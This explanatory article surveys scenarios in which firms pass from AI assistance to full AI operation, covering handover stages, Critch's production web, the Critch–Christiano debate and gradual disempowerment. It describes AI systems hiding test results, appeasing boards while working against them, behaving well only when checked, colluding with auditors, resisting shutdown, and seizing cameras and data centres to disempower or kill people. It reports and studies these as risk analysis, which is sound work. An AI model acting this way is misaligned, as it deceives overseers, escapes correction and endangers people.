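# Scenarios of companies passing from AI assistance to full AI operation

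## What does a company hand over to AI, and in what steps?

Since the 1950s, novelists, economists, AI safety researchers and business consultants have told stories about companies that come to run without people. In many of these stories, a firm first gives its staff AI tools, then lets the software finish whole jobs, then lets it manage, and eventually needs no one to make decisions. The handover is the transfer of a company's work and decisions from people to AI systems. It ends in an AI-run firm, a company whose daily operation and management need no human decisions, whoever owns it. The stories differ on how long the handover takes, what drives it and who holds power afterwards.

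### What people do for a company

People do five things for a company. They carry out its tasks, manage the work, set its strategy, own it, and buy what it makes. Buying is included because some of the scenarios depend on what happens when the customers are no longer people.

A hypothetical parts supplier with 100 employees machines valve housings for farm equipment makers. Of the employees, 62 work on the shop floor, 20 in the office and 10 in engineering. Seven are managers, and the last is the founder, who runs the firm and owns 60% of it. Her relatives own the rest.

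Companies employ managers because nobody can write down in advance what the firm should do in every case. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, who would miss a saving if the market fell. Companies therefore leave such choices to managers. The article also argues that machines cannot take over all of a corporation's decisions as long as circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw. This is a good objection to software that follows fixed rules, but a weaker one to an AI agent, which can respond to a fall in prices without a rule for it.

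An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree, with five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. A chatbot that drafts an email when asked scores low on most of these, while a system that spends a week finding a cheaper steel supplier, negotiating with it and placing the order scores much higher.

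### The six handover stages

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a later example. A company is harder to grade than a vehicle because its accounts office may be two stages ahead of its loading dock, but six stages are enough to classify most of the scenarios.

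At stage 1, AI helps with tasks. A sales clerk at the parts supplier asks a chatbot to draft a quotation, corrects the figures and sends it. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) calls this augmentation, meaning that the person performs the task and produces the output with AI's assistance.

At stage 2, AI carries out whole tasks. An agent reads the customer's drawing, estimates the machining time, looks up steel prices and prepares the finished quotation. The clerk only assigns the job and accepts the result. Short of this lies partial delegation, where a person still has to do an essential step or correct the work, and the gap between partial and full is wide. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks. They estimate that 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable to the agents of October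 2026, and only 2.5% fully. (These figures concern what is technically feasible, not what employers have done.)

They also record four barriers to full delegation. The supplier would meet all of them, so its office would shrink but its shop floor would change little. The most obvious barrier is physical, since a software agent cannot clamp a casting into a lathe. Accountability is a barrier where a person must sign a safety certificate, and trust is one where an angry customer wants to talk to someone face to face. The fourth is access, since the agent may be unable to connect to an old machine's controls.

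At stage 3, AI manages work. One agent splits each order into jobs, assigns them to other agents and to the machinists, checks the results and follows up on delays. *Agentic Software* (2026) predicts this kind of arrangement for programming between 2026 and 2029, with a "product manager agent" turning business needs into specifications for agents that design, write and test software. The supplier's machinists may have an AI manager well before AI can do their jobs, because machining, unlike scheduling, is physical work.

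At stage 4, people only set direction and approve. Robots now load the lathes, and the supplier cannot reach this stage without them or outside firms to do the machining. The founder and two colleagues decide to move into irrigation pumps, and they approve large orders and loans. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides decision-making in AI research into setting direction and authorising consequential steps, and separates both from doing and reviewing the work. The paper also explains why this stage may not last. A process runs only as fast as its slowest step, so once agents do the rest, people become the bottleneck. If agents prepare a quotation in ten minutes and it then waits a day for the founder's approval, the wait takes up more than 99% of the time, and a rival that drops the approval can answer the same morning.

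At stage 5, people hold office in name or not at all. The founder still signs, but she has refused nothing for two years and no longer knows why she would. One scenario in *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reaches this point in 2030. AI systems run entire organisations, and the human leaders approve what the systems recommend because they have learned that the AI is nearly always right. Stages 4 and 5 can look the same from outside, because the same person signs the same form. The difference is whether she could still say no and have a reason. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for any system with a human approver. In that framework, the human at the level above approver is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

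At stage 6, AI-run firms trade and invest for goals that no person set. The supplier sells housings to an AI-run pump maker, which sells pumps to an AI-run mine, which sells ore to the mill that makes the supplier's steel. The supplier's agents spend its profits on more lathes because they pursue growth, though no owner has asked them to.

| Handover stage | Carry out tasks | Manage | Set strategy | Own | Buy |
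|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI helps with tasks | People, with AI help | People | People | People | People |
| 2. AI carries out whole tasks | AI in much of the office, people elsewhere | People | People | People | People |
| 3. AI manages work | AI, and people on the shop floor | AI | People | People | People |
| 4. People only set direction and approve | AI and robots | AI | People, often choosing among AI proposals | People | People |
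| 5. People hold office in name or not at all | AI and robots | AI | AI | People | People |
| 6. AI-run firms trade and invest for ends no person set | AI and robots | AI | AI | People in name, or nobody | Mostly other AI-run firms |

"People" in the last column includes the people at the end of the supply chain. The supplier's direct customers are companies from the start, but until stage 6 the chain still ends with people, such as a farmer who wants a tractor or someone who wants food.

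### Operating, controlling and owning

In the table, people still own the supplier long after they have stopped running it. Operating, controlling and owning a company are already separate. To operate a company is to do and direct its daily work. To control it is to have the power to approve or refuse its major decisions and to replace whoever runs it. To own it is to have the right to what is left after the company has paid everyone else. Fama and Jensen (1983) call owners residual claimants in *Separation of Ownership and Control*.

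At the parts supplier, one woman does all three. Fama and Jensen explain that this suits a small firm because one or two people have the knowledge that matters, and an owner who makes the decisions bears their financial consequences. In a large corporation, shareholders need not have any other role, and managers spend mostly other people's money. To explain how such firms survive, Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps. Someone proposes it (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), someone carries it out (implementation), and someone checks and rewards the result (monitoring). They hypothesise that where decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences, the organisations that last separate the people who approve and check decisions from those who propose and carry them out.

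An AI agent loses nothing when the supplier loses money, so by the same reasoning somebody else should approve and check what it does. At stage 4 the founder at least approves its actions, but by stage 5 her approval is only a formality.

Company law makes similar distinctions. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, places a corporation's business under the management or direction of a board. Each director must be a human being but need not own stock. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove directors without giving a reason. According to *The Delaware Way*, a state account of the law, the board generally makes the business decisions, and only some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

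A Delaware company could therefore let AI do all its work and management and still have human directors, whom the law requires, and human owners, who collect the dividends. The scenarios differ on whether those owners could still control the company.

### Alignment and speed

Much depends on whether the AI does what people want. Pistillo and colleagues describe the alignment problem as the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, including those of their developers and users, rather than unintended goals. Alignment is how closely a system's goals match those values or interests. If the founder tells a purchasing agent to cut costs and it buys steel too weak for the valves, then hides the test results, the agent is misaligned.

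A company or government can also be called aligned, to the degree that it pursues what the people it is meant to serve want. It can drift from this even if each AI system inside it behaves well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment risks, which come from AI systems with the wrong goals, from systemic risks, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. Some of the company scenarios involve a treacherous AI system, while others could happen with only obedient systems operating in a market.

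Speed is the other large difference. In a slow transition the handover takes years or decades, and workers, courts and voters have time to respond. In a fast one it takes months or a few years, usually because AI has begun to improve AI. CFG sorts its stories partly by the speed of AI progress, which it counts as fast if automated research leads quickly to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if progress levels off into narrower systems. The extreme case in CFG's notes on method is a developer that goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in under a month. But the handover can move at a different pace from AI progress. The supplier, for example, might take ten years to replace its lathes, however capable the software becomes.

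### Scenarios, forecasts and models

A narrative scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of events, so that readers can judge whether each step could follow from the one before. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, which officials can use to test whether a policy would work in different futures. The scenarios combine factors that are both important and very uncertain, such as how fast AI improves and how much autonomy people give it. The report assigns the scenarios no likelihoods and stresses that they are not predictions.

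A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event that someone can later check, for instance a 10% chance that a supplier of this size will operate without employees by 2035. An economic model uses equations to link quantities such as wages, output and the price of computing, so an economist can change one assumption and calculate the effect on the rest. The model omits anything that isn't in its equations, such as a founder no longer reading what she signs.

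A scenario can be of more than one kind. CFG cites Shell's energy scenarios, which combine stories with quantitative modelling, and Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed timeline written in 2021. Detail makes a timeline easier to examine, but also more convincing than it should be.

### Why a good story seems likelier than it is

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate cannot correctly be higher, because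 the suspension happens in every case where both events happen. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the explanation that the first group read the question as "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one version.

The handover stages form such a chain, with five steps from stage 1 to stage 6. Suppose a company at any stage has an 80% chance of going on to the next. The chance of reaching stage 2 is then 80%, stage 3 64%, stage 4 51%, stage 5 41% and stage 6 about 33%. The company will probably not reach stage 6, even though each step is likely. The 80% is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. If competition pushes firms through every stage alike, each step might have a 95% chance once the previous one has happened, and the chance of reaching stage 6 would be 77%.

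Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can be reached in many unlikely ways. The supplier might stall at stage 3 because of a lawsuit, a fatal accident, a new law, an expensive robot or a stubborn founder. None of these is very probable alone or makes much of a story, but their combined probability may be high. The same reasoning can also help the scenario writers, because if several routes lead to AI-run firms, that outcome is likelier than any one story about it. A weak link in one story does not refute the others.

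### The families of scenario

The stories fall into seven families. The first is the production web, the researcher Andrew Critch's name for a group of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. The third is the intelligence curse, the idea that states and firms that live on AI income would lose their reason to invest in people, as some oil states have. In the fourth, AI developers automate their own research staff. In the fifth, executives and consultants present the AI-only firm as a business opportunity. The sixth is about companies staffed by ems, software emulations of particular human brains, which their owners can copy and run at different speeds. The seventh is about the self-owning company, which is controlled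 by software and has no human owner or member.

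## How does the "production web" story end with an economy that runs without people?

The "ascended economy" is a forerunner of Critch's production web. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers are supporting families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

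The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that designs batteries, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change makes the company more profitable. Later an investment fund run by an algorithm buys it, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies, which make goods for other automated companies. The economy would show the usual signs of growth, such as new mines, roads and factories, but nobody would have any use for what it made.

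### Can companies do without human customers?

Alexander saw a problem with his own story. The first companies can sell only to people, and later companies can sell to those companies, but every chain should still end with a human customer. Ownership should also trace back to people. A company may belong to a fund that belongs to another fund, but some person put in the original money. No one has a reason to pay for a group of companies that serve only each other, so he thought such a group would probably have to form by accident.

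In Alexander's example, one company makes mining robots out of steel and sells them for money or cheap steel. Another uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money or cheap robots. The two could keep supplying each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander did not know whether a real economy could produce such a loop, but he mentioned two bidding algorithms that accidentally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

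There is reason to expect such a loop to lose money. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy with no people in production or management, whose purpose is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. Goods that consumers never buy, such as an engine sold only to carmakers, have no consumer price, so the calculation assigns them a "shadow price". McAllester reviews the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich's theorem that a production plan is optimal, meaning no small change would improve it, exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

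Suppose the steel company sells $100 million of steel a year to the robot company and spends the $100 million on robots. The two companies also occupy land worth $10 million a year, because farmers could grow food on it. Nobody else buys anything from them, so together they lose $10 million a year. At least one of them therefore loses money, and an optimal plan would leave out this loop.

This works only if all prices ultimately depend on what people buy. McAllester assumes that they do, and leaves open whether an automated economy might drift from this goal as it evolves. He also notes that a market gives rich people more "votes" than poor people, which implies that people with no income would have no votes.

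AI agents can start trading without being told to. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources, needed energy to keep running and received no economic instructions. They still produced things, exchanged them and negotiated over access to opportunities. But the experimenters had supplied the scarcity and the need for energy, and trade among agents falls far short of an economy that excludes people.

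Alexander also worried about long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each is slightly out of line with what the next one wants, the mine may serve nobody. If each layer were 99% faithful and the errors multiplied, the chain would be only 37% faithful. Real errors need not multiply like this, because a customer who gets the wrong steel can send it back.

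He did not expect the ascended economy to happen, because he thought superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. But he thought the world would end up with something like an ascended economy if there were no such sudden jump and the economy grew fast.

### Critch's story, step by step

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch credits Alexander with the idea of companies that run without humans. In Critch's own story, competition pushes the companies together, so the story does not depend on an accidental loop. He tells four versions of it.

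The first, version 1a, starts with a research advance that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some conflicts. The firm has reached stage 3 of the handover, though people still do most of the physical work.

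The tools spread to nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that keep human decision-makers fall behind, which pushes more firms to automate. The most automated firms respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. They begin to trade with one another in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together, these firms can now operate with no input from companies outside the group.

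*Agentic Web* (2025) presents this kind of trade as an advantage. It predicts that agents will produce and transact directly with one another faster than people can, making markets more efficient. It also says that regulators will have to adapt to machine timescales, which they never manage to do in Critch's story.

One of the companies then builds an "engineer assistant", which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are now too slow for these companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that ordinary payments provide.

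Goods are now plentiful and very cheap. Each company seems to be maximising production in its industry, but its real goals are "large and opaque networks of parameters". Developers tuned these parameters during the early boom to produce whatever business practices worked at the time. The companies still have human directors, as at stage 5, but the directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.

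Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have to keep people content. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until humans can no longer survive.

### What the other versions change

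Version 1b starts with engineering. The original product is a coding assistant that replaces engineers up to the level of chief technology officer. Companies also use it to create their own negotiation software. A "manager assistant" comes later and tells the coding software what to build. As in the six handover stages, AI takes over tasks before it takes over management.

In version 1c, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, so the companies need no currency of their own. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

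Version 1d shortens the story to about two years. Its companies are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make their deals and payments through software instead of human managers. A fictional firm, CoinMart, wants people to use its new currency, GasCoin, so it releases open-source software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use this software to build DAOs that look for profitable deals, broker them by email and take a cut. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

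In the second half of the year, a DAO that got rich on the stock market buys control of large real estate companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, who finish 10,000 houses a day with the help of robots. Later the robots replace the carpenters, and the rate rises to 100,000 houses a day. Most people are delighted, and many homeowners receive free cars or yachts so they will not push for regulation.

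In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch notes the resemblance to Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac". Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if materials didn't run out. The DAO story then ends the same way as the others.

### Why Critch tells it four ways

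Critch emphasizes that the four versions share what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It may even be easier to keep one person away by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that person alone.

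In the production web, competition to produce more pushes companies to operate without people. Critch describes this competition as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects temperature. If a company keeps a slow human step, a faster rival takes its business, so the order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs does not matter. He concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not prevent the outcome. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate.

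The four routes make their shared ending more likely only to the extent that they are independent. Critch varies the order of automation, the role of the banks and the speed, but every version assumes competition, governments that fail to act in time, and companies whose real goals are left over from early training. If one of these assumptions is wrong, all four versions become less plausible.

He also assumes that inefficient firms lose out fairly quickly, but some do not. The parts supplier could keep its human managers for years if its customers were loyal and the founder accepted lower profits.

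### Why would a company stop benefiting its shareholders?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged the story in a long exchange with Critch after its publication. He did not dispute that companies would automate, since even a company that served its shareholders perfectly would automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and how the goal of benefiting them would disappear if every machine in the company was trying to achieve it.

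He made the same point about several steps of the story. He asked why the automated chief executive doesn't explain the situation to the directors when they begin to worry. He also asked why, when food and oxygen run short, the machines don't work as hard to secure them as they do to supply their factories with electricity. He added that the argument seemed to apply equally to people trading with one another, who also produce and invest a great deal, mostly to get things that people want.

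Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Something nearly right may not stay that way when repeated often enough, and he gave the example of 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero. He also described how a board might lose control of a chief executive that was well aligned at the start.

At first the directors correct the automated chief executive's course at regular "alignment check-ins". They come to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, an approval bottleneck like the one in stage 4, and as a handicap against competitors. They tell the system to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

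Christiano was not persuaded. He said that a chief executive that keeps the directors content with each decision while moving further from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". If it behaves well only when somebody checks, and knows that its other actions will lead to the directors' deaths, the fault lies in the AI system. Competition may explain why the board gave it so much freedom, but an aligned system would not have used it that way.

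One participant in the discussion suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the system must have been close to aligned, and the board has given up an easy safeguard for a little speed. If it takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system, the system was never close to aligned.

Critch also argued that automated companies might find it much easier to cooperate on simple goals, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting everything people value. The parts of each company that are good at making deals would then grow at the expense of the rest. Each deal would look good for the company that made it, but together the deals would push people out.

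Christiano asked for a concrete case. Suppose American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product could both make more of it by sharing what they know. An American firm that gave its knowledge to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should select against giving it away. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but each would be pursuing its own profit, which it could still pay to its shareholders. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to put a company at a serious disadvantage, and the two did not settle the matter.

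### Which steps need misaligned AI?

| Step in the story | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Software and robots replace managers, engineers and workers | Capable AI and competition |
| Automated companies trade mainly with one another | Capable AI and competition |
| Companies leave human-run banks, or the banks automate | Competition, and governments that allow it |
| Boards give up regular check-ins | Competition, and no agreement among boards |
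| Boards cannot tell service from appeasement | AI that does not report honestly, or a business too complex for it to explain |
| Nobody can shut the companies down | Companies that resist their owners, or people too dependent on them to allow a shutdown |
| Farmland, water and oxygen run out | AI that disregards its owners' survival, or unchecked environmental damage and governments that fail to stop it |

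Critch argues persuasively that obedient AI and ordinary competition could remove people from the companies step by step. Christiano is more persuasive about the ending, because an aligned system could warn the board that the company was heading for disaster even if it couldn't explain every detail of the business.

The strongest argument that the story could end this way without misaligned AI is that a company's share price can rise while its shareholders are harmed. If a company poisons the local water, a shareholder who lives nearby can fall ill even as the shares go up and the software does exactly what the board asked. Alexander made a more extreme version of this point in 2016, suggesting that a company told to maximise shareholder value might kill its shareholders in the process. If thousands of companies each did a little damage of this kind, the total could be enormous.

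Governments, which exist partly to stop this, would also have to fail. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Only a few governments would have to reach an agreement, and they could tolerate some loss of efficiency.

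Critch was less confident, putting the chance at 10% or more that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single system. But he also agreed with a summary of the debate that said the story would no longer seem very plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination, which implies that competition alone is not enough to produce his ending.

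Competition does not always lower standards. Grey and Segerie, whose survey of AI risks includes the production web, contrast financial markets with the drug industry. Financial firms widely adopted trading algorithms for their speed before adequate safeguards were in place, which contributed to sudden crashes. Drug companies also compete hard to reach the market first, but they rarely compete by cutting safety, because regulators can refuse approval, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. Grey and Segerie judged in 2025 that AI development mostly lacked such protections. A government could introduce them, and the boards in Critch's story would then have a rule that applied to all of them at once.

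### Christiano's own failure stories

Christiano published a failure story, *What failure looks like* (2019), two years before Critch's. He argues that AI will make it much easier to achieve what people can measure than what they actually want. For example, software can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate. It is much harder for software to help that person work out whether the candidate would bring about the society they want, because no quick test shows whether the help was good.

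Companies have the same problem with profit. At first they earn it by giving customers something useful, but eventually it comes mostly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. The directors in Critch's story suspect that something is wrong, while these investors are satisfied. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone recognises the failure, because people really will be getting richer for a while. This slow loss of influence has much in common with gradual disempowerment.

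In the second half of the essay, AI systems betray people. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would perform well in training because doing so helps them gain influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Such systems would make themselves useful while people could still correct them, apart from occasional failures, such as an automated company running off with money. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, many of them might stop cooperating at once. This could happen without competition between companies, although competition would put more systems in a position to do it.

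Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a story he had written a few months earlier. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and people can no longer judge its plans, so they judge the results. In early scandals, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing more sensors.

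These measures work for a long time. Meanwhile, the automated factories come to produce mostly parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives do little more than decide how to delegate, and they can sound as if they understand the business only because AI assistants supply their talking points. The United States could still shut everything down, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Competition between states keeps the system running here, as competition between companies does in Critch's story.

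Every machine in this story has the same misaligned goal of making things look good to people in hindsight. Eventually the surest way to achieve it is to seize the cameras and data centres and feed them good news forever. The machines disempower or kill the people who might interfere.

Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. He wrote that he had made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to go from a "kind-of-weird world" to runaway AI progress. The story is set near the fast end of that range, and he thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

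## How could the economy stop serving people without anyone planning it?

In Christiano's stories, people lose influence because AI systems mislead them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose it even if no AI system deceived anyone or tried to seize power. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. CBS News brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

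### Two reasons why institutions serve people

Economies and states serve people partly because people pressure them to, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues call these explicit ways of keeping an institution aligned. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without people, which is implicit alignment. The parts supplier pays its machinists because it needs them to make valve housings. A government builds schools partly because it needs skilled workers to tax.

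AI could remove companies' need for human workers. Once machines can make a supplier's housings on their own, the supplier has no business reason to pay machinists. Explicit controls on companies, such as strikes and boycotts, then weaken too. A strike achieves little if the company can replace the strikers the same day, and a boycott by people with little money costs the company almost nothing.

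The argument doesn't depend on today's institutions being just. States have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But even totalitarian states needed people to staff their security forces, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated state might not face those limits.

Kulveit attributes most of the good behaviour of institutions to their need for people in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a blog post of February 2025. Nobody has measured how much of it comes from that need. Many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need, so votes and sympathy must also have some influence. But pensioners have always lived in societies that needed their children's work.

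### From lost jobs to an economy with other customers

The economic argument starts with companies replacing human workers with AI. Competition pushes them to do this, as in the production web. A company can also copy software for the price of computing, while a machinist needs years of training. Employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. And if students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will study it, which will give employers more reason to buy the software.

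In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) also points out that an employee with new skills can demand higher pay, so a firm may prefer to train a machine. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education.

Earlier machines also destroyed jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different. A calculator took over arithmetic and left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI could do both. Myerson similarly notes that motors replaced muscles and fast communication made human brains more useful, so the twentieth century created a large middle class of people who processed information for big organisations. AI can replace these people, whom Myerson calls "networkers" and identifies as those who could work from home during the pandemic. Like the supplier's machinists, "caretakers", who had to be physically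 present, are less exposed to AI.

The next step is a fall in wages. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages early on would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of it in wages. Output then grows fivefold while labour's share falls to 15%, so wages rise to $75 billion. Workers have more money than before, but their wages can buy only 15% of what the economy makes, down from 60%. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, calls this relative disempowerment. If labour's share fell to 5%, wages would be $25 billion, and workers would be poorer than they were at the start. In the extreme case, which the paper calls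 absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

Companies make what their customers pay for. As farmers and families lose spending power, a valve supplier might switch from making tractor valves to making cooling valves for data centres. Data centre owners might outbid farmers for land and towns for electricity, which would make food and heating more expensive even as software and entertainment became almost free. Eventually, maintaining some of the supply chains that people need to survive might no longer be profitable.

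Finally, markets move too fast and businesses become too complicated for people to check what is going on. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines a board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The first companies to hand over decisions do well, so their experience gives them no warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how such dependence reinforces itself: once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up, and shutting it down becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

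*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this argument as a flowchart that runs from AI with general capabilities, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford basic needs. The chart makes the order of the steps clear, but some steps have much more support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People steer the economy by working and spending | Evidence: labour's share of GDP and consumer spending |
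| Companies replace most human work | Argument from cost and competition, assuming AI that outperforms people at nearly everything |
| Wages collapse | A simplified model; no economy has gone through it |
| People lose most of their spending power | Assumption that neither investments nor redistribution replace wages |
| Production turns to other buyers | Argument, which needs AI systems to control a large share of spending |
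| People can no longer check decisions | Argument, with some evidence from automated trading |
| People cannot reverse the change | Argument from the combined weakening of economy, state and culture |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the last step, the permanent loss of human influence, as a separate condition. People can depend on AI and still be able to change its goals or withdraw its authority, so the loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to reverse it.

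### How the economy weakens the state and culture

States need citizens for taxes, for armies and police, and for running offices and courts. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, a government would lose much of its reason to keep its citizens productive and content, as has already happened in some oil states. A government that relies on human soldiers has to consider that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

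People could lose control of institutions through the pursuit of efficiency, without a tyrant seizing power. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and will remove it for sensible reasons. Elections could continue while AI systems draft the laws, interpret them and advise the politicians who pass them.

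In the paper, culture covers beliefs, customs, art and media. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them. A sect that tells its members to starve themselves soon dies out, but AI systems could keep promoting its ideas after its members were dead. A small early example in the paper is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was slight, but the character had spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

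The economy, the state and culture also influence one another. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same to remove limits on automation, and the extra earnings could give them more to spend on influence.

People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden from one institution to the other. Citizens would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer needed them. If the state regulated AI-made media to protect culture, it would gain power over what citizens believe. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if AI-made culture had not already changed what voters wanted.

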